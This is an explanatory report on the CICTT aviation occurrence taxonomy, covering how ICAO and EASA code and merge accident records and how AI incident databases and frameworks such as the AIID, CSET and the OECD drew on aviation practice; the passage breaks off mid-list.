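# The CICTT aviation occurrence taxonomy as a model for AI incident taxonomies

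## Why aviation needed shared categories, and how its records are merged

The CICTT aviation occurrence taxonomy is a standard list of categories for aviation accidents and incidents, each with a code, a definition and rules for its use. The CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team (CICTT) wrote it. This is a joint team of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a partnership of US government and industry. The shared categories let authorities compare and merge records from separate reporting systems. People who collect reports of harm from artificial intelligence have no such common list, and they often cite aviation as the field to imitate.

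Aviation authorities need shared categories to combine their counts of occurrences. Suppose one national authority files every aircraft that leaves the side or end of a runway as a runway excursion, while its neighbour files those that do so on landing as landing accidents, together with hard landings and collapsed landing gear. Each authority can follow its own trend, but they cannot add their figures together to count runway excursions, because the neighbour's total includes other kinds of events and omits aircraft that ran off during take-off. To get a combined count, someone would have to reread the files.

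The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes the same problem in *The role of Taxonomies*: reports come from many places in many formats, and analysts can learn little from pooled data that rest on different definitions. The problem still occurs. In the Asia-Pacific region, a group that monitors airspace safety collected data under its own categories. ICAO describes how safety officials mapped those categories onto the CICTT list to work out what the data meant for the risk of midair collision.

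### Accidents, incidents and hazards

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation contains the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents, and its definitions determine what enters the records. *Occurrence Class Taxonomy*, published by the aviation safety website SKYbrary, reproduces the definition of an accident. An accident must take place between the moment anyone boards an aircraft with the intention of flight and the moment everyone has disembarked. During that time, either someone must die or be seriously injured through being in the aircraft, touching part of it or standing in its jet blast, or the aircraft must suffer serious structural damage or disappear.

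The Annex defines an incident as an occurrence, other than an accident, that "affects or could affect the safety of operation", as quoted in the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) document *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology*. An incident counts as serious if an accident nearly happened. The CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017) uses "occurrence" for both accidents and incidents because the two generally differ only in the degree of injury or damage. A mid-air collision and a near collision therefore share a category, and analysts can study the harmless cases to learn about the fatal ones.

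The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published comparable definitions for AI in 2024. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly injures people's health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates human rights or other legally protected rights, or harms property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident.

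Aviation and AI reporting use "hazard" and "incident" differently. The CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team's *Hazard Definitions and Usage Notes* (2014) quotes ICAO's definition of a hazard as "a condition or object" with the potential to cause injury, damage or loss of function. An aviation hazard is therefore not an event, and mountains around an aerodrome are a hazard even when nothing goes wrong. An AI hazard in the OECD's sense is closer to an aviation incident, and an AI incident in which someone dies is closer to an aviation accident. Anyone comparing counts from the two fields has to translate the terms first.

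An AI incident database collects reports of such events, and its editors sort and label the reports so that others can search and count them. For example, the Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of harms and near harms, and the OECD runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which draws on news reports.

### Who formed CICTT, and what it produces

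CAST grew out of a 1997 target to cut the aviation accident rate by 80 per cent over ten years. A White House commission set this target for the US government and the industry in February, and in December another commission called for a joint safety plan with ways to measure progress, according to SKYbrary's article *Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST)*. CAST and ICAO set up the taxonomy team in 1999. According to SKYbrary's article *CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team (CICTT)*, the founders wanted to remove obstacles to analysing and sharing safety data. They also complained that older taxonomies often had no place for hazards introduced by new technologies and aircraft.

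The team's members come from airlines, aircraft and engine manufacturers, pilot associations, regulators, accident investigation boards and ICAO. CICTT lists members from the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Italy and the Netherlands, and from the European Union as a body. ICAO and CAST each provide a co-chair. The people who write the definitions include some who will have to code with them and some whose products the records will describe.

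Besides occurrence categories, the team maintains standard groupings of aircraft by make, model and series, and of engines by make, model and submodel. It also maintains a list of flight phases, a taxonomy of human factors and a "positive taxonomy". Its 2014 hazard taxonomy sorts hazards into environmental, technical, organisational and human families. The aircraft and engine groupings matter as much for merging records as the occurrence categories do. If two databases spell or subdivide an aircraft model differently, nobody can use the merged records to find out how often that model has a given kind of failure.

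### The path of one record

ICAO's system for accident and incident data is called Accident/Incident Data Reporting, or ADREP. According to ICAO's *E2 & Annex 13 Reporting* (2026), ADREP consists of a taxonomy and a database, and ECCAIRS, the European Co-ordination Centre for Accident and Incident Reporting Systems, is the software that implements it. In the taxonomy, an entity, such as an aircraft, has attributes, such as its flight phase. Most attributes have a list of permitted values, and both attributes and values have definitions.

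The Network of Analysts' *ECCAIRS Coding Guidance Chapter 2* (2022) gives an example that can be used to trace a European record. The crew of an airliner see an engine-failure warning while climbing after take-off, then return and land safely at the departure airport.

The crew report the event to their airline, and the airline reports it to the national aviation authority. Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 makes this compulsory within 72 hours of the reporter becoming aware of the occurrence. EASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting in Support of Safety Intelligence* (2026) describes three ways to submit a report: a web form on the European reporting portal, a completed PDF, or a file that the airline exports from its safety database. The portal automatically maps answers on the web form to the ECCAIRS taxonomy.

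An officer at the authority then turns the report into a record. If air traffic control has reported the same event, the officer must group both reports under one file number so that the merged database doesn't count one engine failure twice. The officer writes a short headline and a narrative, and selects values for the coded fields. Part of the finished record might look like this.

| Question | ADREP field and number | Entry |
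|---|---|---|
| What happened, in brief? | Headline (601) | Aircraft return due to engine shut down |
| How severe was it? | Occurrence class (431) | Incident, or serious incident |
| What kind of occurrence was it? | Occurrence category (430) | SCF–PP, the CICTT code for powerplant failure or malfunction |
| Which events made it up? | Event type (390) | The engine failure, then the return |
| When in the flight? | Flight phase (121) | Climb |
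| Which aircraft? | Manufacturer/model (21), serial number (254) | Model from the standard list; 061 |

The CICTT category is one of fifteen mandatory fields common to all European records, and a further fourteen describe the aircraft and its flight. The category is narrow in scope, since the occurrence class records severity and the event types record the detailed facts. The Network of Analysts warns coders that the category is not necessarily the cause. In ICAO's training slides, *Taxonomy / Using E2* (2026), explanatory factors, such as the fit between people and equipment, have their own fields.

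The record then goes from the national authority to the European Central Repository, which received more than 350,000 reports in 2024. Far fewer records reach ICAO. The state that conducts an investigation must send ICAO a data report on accidents to aircraft above 2,250 kg and on incidents to aircraft above 5,700 kg, so the engine failure reaches the world database only if a state investigates it and the airliner is heavy enough, as nearly all airliners are. Accidents also require an early notification and, within 30 days, a preliminary report, though ICAO plans to drop the ADREP version of the preliminary report. ICAO held a little over 45,000 records when it moved them to new software, a fraction of what Europe collects in one year. The two databases use compatible labels but cover different populations of events, so a rate calculated from one cannot be used in place of a rate from the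 other.

After states classify occurrences to aeroplanes above 5,700 kg, the Occurrence Validation Study Group is responsible for reviewing their classifications, according to ICAO's *Updates on Annex 13 and DOC 9756 Amendments*. The group's members include US and European agencies, Boeing and Airbus. Even professional investigators evidently need supervision to agree on how to apply written definitions.

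### Taxonomy, format, software and law

Merging aviation records depends on four separate things, not on ADREP or ECCAIRS alone. One is the taxonomy, which defines the fields in a record and the values allowed in each. ICAO has adopted CICTT's mature lists, including the occurrence categories and flight phases, into ADREP, which is a subset of the ECCAIRS taxonomy.

Airlines export their data as E5X files, a form of XML (a standard way of labelling data in text), so that computers can transfer thousands of records without anyone retyping them. A valid E5X file may still list a runway excursion under the wrong category, because the format does not ensure that the codes are accurate.

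Software gives officers menus, storage and a way to exchange records. According to EASA's *Our Mission*, ECCAIRS grew out of work that followed a European Commission study of incident reporting, started in 1989. The Commission's Joint Research Centre examined how to integrate safety data from existing, incompatible sources, and the work also aimed to equip member states that had no automated system.

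Another part is the legal duty to report, without which the other parts would have few records to work with. Annex 13 requires states to report to ICAO, and the European regulation requires organisations and individual staff to report to authorities. Despite the Annex 13 duty, ICAO's *Introduction to ECCAIRS 2* (2026) reported in June 2026 that a high number of states were still not fully compliant with their ADREP obligations, although the taxonomy was decades old and ICAO offered basic reporting software free of charge. Anyone planning to copy aviation's taxonomy for AI has to account for this, because the list of categories is the easiest of the four parts to copy but does not produce records.

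### Target taxonomies and partial adoption

CICTT offers what it calls "target" taxonomies, for organisations to adopt when they plan and build new safety systems. It states that it does not expect governments or companies to change existing systems or definitions at once. This was probably the only approach open to it, since recoding an archive is expensive and risks making an authority's older and newer figures hard to compare. As a result, old and new schemes coexist for a long period, and somebody has to translate between them.

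According to ICAO's *Reporting and ADREP data*, a state with its own system may now officially keep it and connect it to ECCAIRS 2 through a programming interface that converts its codes. EASA's *Taxonomy Browser* states that authorities using ECCAIRS 2 directly may also add their own fields and value lists.

Australia has adopted the shared scheme only in part. The ATSB keeps its own three-level hierarchy, whose structure generally follows ICAO's ADREP 2000 model. The top level has six groups: operational, technical, airspace, infrastructure, environment and consequential events. The ATSB includes a category only if its occurrences are commonly reported or are rare but important, because it believes a fairly simple scheme greatly improves data quality.

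Some of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's (ATSB) categories convert to CICTT's without loss. The ATSB has separate entries for hard landings and wheels-up landings, and CICTT puts both under abnormal runway contact, so a translator need only combine them. Conversion is harder when one ATSB category covers two CICTT categories, because the label doesn't record which one applies. The ATSB's "loss of control" includes aircraft in the air and on the ground, which CICTT separates, so a translator must use the flight phase to divide the records. "Cabin injuries" covers both illness and injury, which CICTT separates into medical and cabin safety events. The flight phase doesn't distinguish these, so someone must read the narrative.

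Definitions of severity can change too. Until the end of 2022, the ATSB counted an occurrence involving an aircraft as an accident if any property was seriously damaged. Since January 2023, the classification has depended on injuries to people, damage to the aircraft itself, and whether the aircraft is missing or inaccessible. Australian accident counts from before and after that date are therefore not quite comparable, even within one agency's database.

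### ECCAIRS 2 and the ADREP update

ICAO adopted the original ECCAIRS in 2004. After a 2017 decision, EASA took over the technical work from the Joint Research Centre and rebuilt the system as a web platform, ECCAIRS 2. Uniting Aviation's *ECCAIRS 2* describes the platform as fully operational from 2021. ICAO and the European Union agreed in May 2023 that ICAO would use it for ADREP, and in April 2025 ICAO invited its member states to report through it. ICAO's *ECCAIRS 2* announces that ICAO's own platform is now live, and ICAO staff were still training states in Lima and Bangkok in mid-2026.

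States can submit reports to ICAO on the platform for free. A state that wants its own database pays EASA between €10,000 a year for Annex 13 reporting alone and €183,000 a year for the full system with up to 10,000 reports a month. Some organisations still run the old version locally. It has received no taxonomy updates since 2019, so their menus lack anything EASA and ICAO have added since then.

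ICAO says it is updating the ADREP taxonomy, but gives neither a date nor an outline of the changes. It names its own accident investigation section as the taxonomy's maintainer, while EASA says detailed management has passed to EASA. Both accounts can be true if EASA maintains the large ECCAIRS taxonomy and ICAO maintains the part of it that states must use for ADREP. The number of occurrence categories is also uncertain. CICTT's December 2017 edition contains 36, but ICAO told trainees in August 2026 that there were 37. The difference may be only a counting error, but an authority that wants its menus to match ICAO's will need to check.

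## How the occurrence categories work

Version 4.7 of the CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team's category document, dated December 2017, appears to be current. Its 36 categories include "other" and "unknown". Version 4.6, from October 2013, also had 36. An attachment groups the categories by type of operation, and it has 37 lines because it lists navigation errors under both airborne and ground operations. ICAO's trainers may have got their figure of 37 by counting those lines.

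### What an entry contains

Every entry has a name, a code, a short definition and usage notes. Runway excursion (RE), for example, means "a veer off or overrun off the runway surface". The notes settle cases that the definition leaves open. They restrict the category to take-off and landing, include deliberate excursions, and require the code even when another event caused the aircraft to leave the runway. The code therefore applies when a pilot steers off the runway to avoid a vehicle. If a pilot strays off a taxiway, the coder must choose another category, usually navigation error or loss of control on the ground.

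Several entries that CICTT rewrote in 2013 divide their notes into inclusions, exclusions and crossovers. The entry for collisions and near collisions between aircraft in flight (MAC) includes genuine alerts from collision-avoidance equipment but excludes false alerts from faulty equipment, which belong under system failure. Its crossovers require a second code, NAV, if a navigation error brought the aircraft too close together. Exclusions usually name the category to use instead, so CICTT can seldom change one entry without checking related entries.

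The categories describe several kinds of fact.

| Code | Name | What it covers | Kind of fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE | Runway excursion | An aircraft veers off or overruns the runway | What happened |
| LOC–I | Loss of control in flight | The crew lose control, or the aircraft departs from its intended path | What happened |
| ICE | Icing | Ice, snow or frost on the aircraft impairs control or performance | Conditions met |
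| SCF–PP | Powerplant failure or malfunction | An engine, propeller or related part fails | What failed |
| ADRM | Aerodrome | Faults in runways, lighting, signs or rescue services, with or without an aircraft | What failed |
| LALT | Low altitude operations | A collision or near collision during deliberate low flying | What the crew were doing |
| SEC | Security related | Hijacking, sabotage, suicide and similar acts | Intent |
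| UNK | Unknown | Too little information to choose a category | State of the evidence |

The occurrence categories overlap. If an aircraft picks up ice, goes out of control and catches fire on impact, three categories describe the event correctly. The overlap does little harm as long as coders may choose more than one category. Multiple coding also lets a specialist in icing find every icing event, whatever happened to the aircraft afterwards. CICTT justifies multiple coding by its main purpose, accident prevention, for which investigators should record every pertinent element.

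### Which categories go together

The Network of Analysts advises European coders to select every category that applies, which is usually more than one. ICAO recommends entering them in the order the events occurred. Fire after impact (F–POST) must always accompany another category. "Unknown" must be used alone, except that a coder may add F–POST, for example when an aircraft burned after a crash that has not yet been explained. "Other" is for events that no existing category covers.

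Some categories are mutually exclusive, and the choice between them can depend on what the crew knew or intended. Suppose an aeroplane hits a power line. If the crew had control and were flying normally en route, the category is controlled flight into terrain (CFIT). If they were spraying crops, it is low altitude operations (LALT). If they had already lost control, it is loss of control in flight (LOC–I), and if the collision was deliberate, it is a security event.

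The rules conflict for collisions with obstacles during take-off or landing. The CFIT entry assigns all of these collisions to a separate category, CTOL. But except for rotorcraft, the CTOL entry covers only those in which the crew knew where the obstacle was. An aeroplane that hits a mast the crew didn't know about on take-off therefore has no clear category, and two careful coders could classify it differently.

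The rules are clear for an engine failure followed by loss of control. Suppose one engine of a twin-engined aircraft fails during the climb. The aircraft can fly on the other engine, but the crew let it slow down too much and it stalls. The coder assigns SCF–PP for the engine and LOC–I for the stall. If the engine had stopped because the tanks were empty, the fuel category would replace SCF–PP. If the mechanical failure itself had made the aircraft uncontrollable, the coder would assign SCF–PP alone. The LOC–I total therefore omits aircraft that a mechanical failure made uncontrollable, so an analyst counting every aircraft that went out of control must also search the system-failure records.

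A landing with the wheels up counts as abnormal runway contact (ARC). If the crew forgot to lower the landing gear, the coder assigns ARC alone. If a hydraulic fault kept the gear up, the coder adds SCF–NP, the code for a failure outside the powerplant. The second code lets analysts separate technical faults from forgetfulness while still counting all gear-up landings under ARC. If the gear comes down properly but collapses during the landing roll, ARC applies only if an event on the ARC list, such as a hard landing, also happened.

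### Merging two databases

The following example uses databases from two fictional authorities, Northland and Southland, with four occurrences each. The last column shows what Southland would record if it coded only the first event in each sequence.

| Authority | Invented occurrence | All applicable categories | First event only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Engine fails; crew later lose control | SCF–PP, LOC–I | – |
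| Northland | Hydraulic fault; gear-up landing | SCF–NP, ARC | – |
| Northland | Hard landing; aircraft overruns runway | ARC, RE | – |
| Northland | Bird strike | BIRD | – |
| Southland | Engine fails; crew later lose control | SCF–PP, LOC–I | SCF–PP |
| Southland | Ice builds up; crew lose control | ICE, LOC–I | ICE |
| Southland | Wind shear on landing; aircraft overruns runway | WSTRW, RE | WSTRW |
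| Southland | Crew forget the gear; gear-up landing | ARC | ARC |

If both authorities use multiple coding, the merged file has eight occurrences and 14 category entries. Loss of control and abnormal runway contact appear three times each, and runway excursion twice. Adding the category totals doesn't give the number of occurrences, because one occurrence can count toward several categories. Percentages should therefore be calculated from the eight occurrences. Loss of control featured in 37.5% of them, and the percentages for all categories add up to 175%.

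Now suppose Southland codes only the first event in each occurrence. The merged file still has eight occurrences, but loss of control falls from three to one and runway excursions from two to one. Southland, which had twice as many losses of control as Northland, seems to have had none. Every code in the file is a valid CICTT code and describes something that happened, so a check for invalid values would find no error.

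Official rules have differed in a similar way. The April 2013 edition of ICAO's *ECCAIRS Aviation Data Definition Standard* forbids coders to combine ARC with undershoot/overshoot, the category for touching down off the runway. CICTT's own document has no such ban. A coder could therefore give a hard touchdown just short of the runway two codes under CICTT's document but only one under ICAO's standard.

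*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) combines records from 128 source codes into 279,485 occurrences without converting each source's labels for the class of occurrence. The software accepted three values (accident, incident and combat loss) and changed everything else, including blanks, to "accident". Accidents make up 99.17 per cent of the occurrences, a figure that Kolomiiets attributes to the mapping and not to aviation. The dataset has no class for serious incidents, although several of its sources publish one. Occurrence class is a separate field from occurrence category, but a similar default rule would distort category data in the same way.

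### What revisions do to trend lines

The category document opens with a record of revisions going back to 2004. The revisions matter because states use the number of occurrences in each category to set priorities. ICAO's *Standardized Framework for N HRC identification* (2024), on choosing national high-risk categories, recommends counting accidents and serious incidents by CICTT category over at least five years and using a five-year rolling average. A change in a definition can distort that average until it no longer includes any years counted under the old definition.

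Bird strikes got their own category, BIRD, in October 2008. Coders had previously filed them under "other", and CICTT suggests that users update their old data by replacing "other" with BIRD wherever a bird strike occurred. Without this update, a graph would show bird strikes rising from zero in 2008 and "other" falling. Recoding may still miss some bird strikes. If a bird wrecked an engine, an earlier coder might have chosen only SCF–PP (powerplant failure or malfunction), and a search of the "other" records would not find the case.

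Before October 2013, the cabin safety category included medical emergencies, except those of crew members and of patients on medical evacuation flights. Since then, all medical emergencies have belonged to a new category, MED. The number of recorded cabin events would therefore fall in 2013 even if nothing on board had changed. Adding the two categories does not restore the old series, because MED includes the cases that the cabin category excluded. To get a continuous series, an analyst has to either find the passengers' emergencies in the older cabin records or remove the previously excluded cases from the newer MED records.

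Navigation errors also became a category in 2013, and in many cases coders were instructed to use it alongside the categories for runway incursions and losses of separation. Such a change raises the number of codes per occurrence. The number of occurrences stays the same, and the totals for the older categories may too, but any share calculated from all codes changes.

Changes of wording can also change which events a category covers. In April 2013, CICTT replaced "collisions" with "occurrences" in a note on ground handling, which extended the note to everything that goes wrong while passengers board or leave. The definition of runway incursion changed more. ICAO's 2013 value list retains two superseded versions, marked with asterisks, that required a collision, a risk of one or evasive action. The later definition requires only that an aircraft, vehicle or person be on the protected area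 incorrectly. More events meet that definition, so an authority's count could rise in the year it adopted the new wording even if safety had not changed. Keeping the old values at least lets an analyst see which definition a coder used.

CICTT fitted unmanned aircraft into the existing categories instead of creating new ones. In 2011 it added notes that put failures of the data link between aircraft and operator under non-powerplant system failure (SCF–NP), and some departures from the intended path after the link is lost under loss of control in flight (LOC–I). In April 2013 it extended the definition of an occurrence to unmanned aircraft with a design or operational approval, and excluded deliberately flying them into the ground from controlled flight into terrain (CFIT). The 2017 edition added flat batteries to the fuel category. CICTT had created new categories in 2008 for glider towing,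 for gliders and balloons that lose lift, and for loads slung beneath helicopters.

Notes are less disruptive than new categories, since the old codes remain valid and nobody has to reclassify records. But drone and airliner occurrences can now count toward the same total. If drone flights multiply, loss of control may appear to become more common even though airliners are as safe as before. Analysts need a field for the kind of aircraft to tell the two apart, and a count of flights to tell whether the risk has changed.

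### How consistently people and software assign the categories

Jonk, de Vries and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Processing of Aviation Occurrence Reports for Safety Management*, tested whether software could reproduce the categories in Canada's daily occurrence reports (CADORS). They trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on the narratives of 152,562 reports, each coded with one or more of 27 ADREP occurrence categories. They compared its predictions with the existing codes on 42,446 other reports. Its top prediction matched one of the existing codes in 88 per cent of these reports, and at least one of its top two predictions did in 95 per cent. It reproduced the complete set of codes in 70 per cent.

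The 70 per cent figure is the relevant one for multiple coding, but it probably overstates how well the model does it. The published scores imply that the reports had only about 1.2 categories each, so the model usually had to find just one. That average is also low compared with the Network of Analysts' statement that several categories usually apply. Perhaps most Canadian reports describe simple events, or perhaps coders leave out secondary categories; it is not possible to tell which from the scores. About 80 per cent of the reports came from one organisation, the air traffic service NAV CANADA, so their wording may be more uniform than in a merged international file. However, BERT is far weaker than current language models, so newer software might score higher.

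The same team trained a model on human-factors labels, such as confusion and fatigue, from NASA's voluntary reporting system. The model reproduced each report's full set of labels in only 20 per cent of cases. Jonk and colleagues think low agreement among the people who assigned the labels is a likely cause. They also point out that those reports had more labels each, which makes an exact match harder, so the gap between 70 and 20 per cent doesn't measure how much clearer the occurrence categories are.

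EASA has reason to automate coding because reporting in its member states doubled in eight years while staffing did not, according to *AI and Data 4 Safety*, a 2025 presentation by Powel, the agency's head of safety data management. To make coding more consistent and detailed and save staff time, EASA planned tools to summarise reports, infer the mandatory fields, propose updates when follow-up reports arrive and suggest risk scores. It scheduled the risk-scoring tools for the second quarter of 2025 and the others for the fourth. People would still be involved in the processing. The presentation contains no accuracy results.

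Consistency is less useful if the software is wrong. A program that always omitted LOC–I after an engine failure would produce a smooth trend line that was too low. Powel also worries that automated tools may leave out the unusual details that matter most in rare accidents, especially if an airline's software interprets a report before the authority's software does. Powel suggests that software could instead group the narratives by theme directly, which would make taxonomies "almost obsolete". But authorities would still need stable definitions to compare one year or country with another.

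No published study seems to have measured how often two trained people independently give the same occurrence the same CICTT categories. This is a surprising gap for a scheme whose purpose is common coding. Authorities have certainly treated consistency as a problem: EASA's *Coding Guide* (2010) was already a checklist for making ECCAIRS entries more uniform. Studies of neighbouring tasks give some idea of the difficulty:

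- **Severity.** *A Practical Approach to using Supervised Machine Learning Models to Classify Aviation Safety Occurrences* (2025) reports that people within one investigation authority may disagree on whether an event is an incident or a serious incident. The answer can decide whether the authority must investigate.
- **Hazards in narratives.** In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026), three reviewers marked up 232 aviation narratives. Their agreement on whether a narrative contained any hazard was 0.49 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For environmental factors it was 0.46.
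- **Human error.** Olsen (2011), in *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, found low consensus among air traffic controllers and human-factors specialists who used a standard classification of human error on military air traffic incidents. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (2016) found the same classification reliable, both between coders and when coders repeated their own work, though it still saw room for better training.

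Coders probably find it easier to agree on runway excursions than on fatigue, because they can usually establish where the aircraft went. The CICTT rules that depend on what a crew knew, or on whether a failure made an aircraft uncontrollable, require more judgement. A useful test would be to give the same narratives to coders from several authorities and report their agreement on each category and on the complete set of codes.

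## What AI incident databases, CSET and the OECD took from aviation

AI incident databases and reporting frameworks often cite aviation but not CICTT, so the CICTT taxonomy is an analogy for AI incident classification rather than a documented source of it. The terms CICTT, ADREP, ECCAIRS and ICAO do not appear in the founding paper of the AI Incident Database (AIID), in the OECD's 2023 and 2025 reports on AI incidents, or in the text and endnotes of two briefs from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The aviation sources in these documents are American accident databases, an American investigation board and the legal definitions of an aircraft accident.

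### Accident records and software flaws as models for the AIID

McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, introduced the AIID because companies were repeating mistakes that nobody had recorded in one place. McGregor argues that air travel owes much of its safety to a shared database of accidents and incidents, and reports that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. McGregor attributes the fall to decades of better safety systems and training, so the figure does not show how much the database or its categories contributed.

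The paper illustrates its model with the accident database of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Users can search the narratives and filter the records by location, weather, severity, aircraft, operator and flight phase. The AIID copied this combination of search and filters. However, its built-in filters covered only the incident number, the dates, and each report's title, source, author and submitter, not the kind of failure that had occurred.

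McGregor left classification to outside groups, each of which could add its own taxonomy. One group might label incidents by industry and another by type of unfairness, and users could combine both sets of labels. The precedent was Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that then held 141,076 software flaws and exposures. CVE gives each flaw a number, which other organisations use to attach severity scores and analyses.

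McGregor's design for the AIID avoids "a single shared universal ontology", which is close to the opposite of what CICTT set out to write. One reason is that aviation accidents happen in a well-defined setting, whereas people can use AI anywhere. The other is that the AIID then belonged to the Partnership on AI, whose corporate and non-profit members disagreed too much to endorse a common view. They could not agree to support a Google competition to reduce bias in image classifiers, for example.

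The AIID also counts events differently from aviation authorities. Its incident 3 grouped 18 reports on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Under Annex 13, an accident involves a single flight, so aviation authorities would count each crash separately.

The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* repeats the argument from air safety but attributes the database it takes as a model to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. McGregor's paper had named the NTSB, though it cited an FAA web page. This discrepancy suggests general inspiration from aviation more than close study of either agency's coding rules. *Defining an "AI Incident"* also says that AI lacks aviation's clear definitions, so editors accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules. These rules resemble CICTT's usage notes, but they determine whether an event enters the database rather than how it is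 categorized.

### Confidential reports and accident investigators

*Why We Need to Know More*, a 2022 conference poster by Turri and Dzombak, compares three public collections of AI incidents and lists four older systems as precedents. One is CVE, and the other three are American aviation systems: the NTSB's database, an FAA service that searches 11 safety databases at once, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The ASRS holds over a million confidential reports from pilots, flight attendants, mechanics and others. Turri and Dzombak suggest that AI developers and users would also report more if reporting didn't put their reputations at risk.

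They also recommend the ASRS taxonomy as a model. Their poster is unusual in this, because most AI authors admire aviation's databases or institutions without mentioning its labels. They distinguish the observable features of an event from its underlying factors. If a chatbot gives harmful dieting advice, for example, the advice is observable, while a gap in the training data would be an underlying factor. They see the ASRS as an example of how recording observable features thoroughly helps analysts find the underlying factors.

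The second step may be hard to copy. Jonk and colleagues suspected low agreement on the human-factors labels from this same system, NASA's ASRS. Those labels describe underlying factors, so the ASRS may be least consistent in the area where Turri and Dzombak most want AI databases to improve.

The CSET brief *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) borrows institutions from aviation. It proposes mandatory reports from AI companies, voluntary reports on events outside the mandate, and a channel for the public to report incidents. It also proposes an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, as the NTSB does for transport accidents. The NTSB cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations, but its findings inform regulators and legislators. Dixon and Frase also want AI equivalents of flight recorders, which might preserve a snapshot of a model's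 technical data during an incident.

Dixon and Frase recommend a "standardized and authoritative classification system" and go on to describe a standard set of information for every report, with allowances for different sectors. This is a list of data elements and, unlike CICTT's list, it leaves open which values each element may take. Their evidence for the recommendation comes mainly from American healthcare. The National Quality Forum, a non-profit organisation, publishes a list of serious medical events for states to use in mandatory reporting. Some states use the list as written, some alter it and others write their own, so analysts struggle to combine the results into national figures. Aviation's shared categories were designed to solve this problem, but Dixon and Frase do not discuss them.

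Their transport evidence for mandatory reporting is weaker than it looks. The US road safety regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driving assistance between 2016 and 2021. After it made reporting compulsory, it recorded 522 crashes involving automated driving systems in less than two years. The difference between the number of investigations and the number of reports does not measure the effect of compulsory reporting.

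### The CSET AI Harm Framework

CSET had already published its own classification, Hoffmann and Frase's AI Harm Framework, in July 2023. It sets out what counts as harm from AI and how to sort it. The framework requires four elements to be present, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Judging by the definition that Dixon and Frase take from the framework in their 2024 brief, these are an AI system, an entity that experiences harm, the harm itself, and a direct link between that harm and the system's behaviour.

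*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes how the framework divides harms. Tangible harm must involve observable injury, loss or damage, as when a driverless car hits a pedestrian. Discrimination by hiring software would usually be intangible. The framework also separates harm that has happened from harm that may happen, and includes categories such as physical health or safety, financial loss and human-rights violations.

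The AIID hosts a detailed version called CSETv1. The OECD counts 70 criteria in it, covering the AI system, sector, place, date and organisations involved as well as the harm. The AIID also hosts a taxonomy called Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), which records what an AI system was for, what technology it used and why it failed technically. Annotators can mark GMF labels as "known" or "potential", which is useful when the only evidence is a news story. Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of the AIID's taxonomies to the whole database.

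CSET's framework classifies the results of an event, while CICTT's categories mostly classify the event itself. Aviation records results separately, using lists in ICAO's *ADREP Taxonomy* for injury level and aircraft damage. An analyst could use CSET's categories to find cases in which an AI system injured someone, but not to find every case in which a chatbot invented a fact, because such an error can cause financial loss, damage to someone's reputation or no harm.

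### CSET's list of report components

In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) listed nine components for a mandatory report: the type of event, type of harm, mechanism of harm, severity factors, technical information, context, people and organisations involved, response, and ethical impact. They compared AI databases and frameworks with seven reporting systems from other sectors. Two of the seven belong to the NTSB, one for aircraft accidents and one for transport accidents in general.

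Dixon and Frase found that the older sectors recorded near misses and existing safeguards more rigorously than AI databases did, so they included both in their list. Healthcare influenced these choices as much as transport did, so the choices did not come from aviation alone. Dixon and Frase also repeated the proposal for an investigation agency like the NTSB.

They preferred the OECD's seven categories of harm to CSET's own division into tangible and intangible harm. They considered CSET's approach more adaptable, but thought a more descriptive list would make it easier to analyse reports in bulk. They left a severity scale for later research, although the transport and healthcare systems they examined already had one.

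Dixon and Frase also say that AI initiatives have used reporting in other sectors, such as aviation, as "a template". Their endnote cites Turri and Dzombak's later full paper and the paper that introduced the GMF taxonomy. Neither GMF's headings nor the systems named on Turri and Dzombak's poster correspond to CICTT's occurrence categories, so the word "template" fits only loosely.

### Definitions from aviation law

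The OECD came closest to ICAO's wording. In the OECD's *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition*, Perset, Aranda and colleagues (2023) collected definitions from laws and technical standards in many fields. They wanted a future AI reporting framework to align with existing regimes, including those for product safety, cybersecurity and aviation accidents.

For aviation, the OECD quoted European Union Regulation 996/2010 and the US Code of Federal Regulations. Both define an incident in almost the same words as ICAO's Annex 13, so the OECD drew on ICAO's definitions indirectly, through European and American law, without naming ICAO.

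The OECD chose "incident" over aviation's term "accident" for events that do harm. Perset and colleagues point out that "accident" can mislead when someone causes harm on purpose, as in cybersecurity. The OECD's experts also moved near misses into the "hazard" class because they saw no objective way to decide how close an event had come to causing harm. European aviation law requires a similar judgement, since it defines a serious incident by a "high probability of an accident". Dixon and Frase separated near misses from hazards again in 2025. Their example of a near miss is a self-driving car that fails to stop at a stop sign when no other cars are at the intersection.

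### How the OECD chose 29 criteria

In the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out what a report of an AI incident should contain. They began with 88 candidate criteria from four sources, none of them an aviation system:

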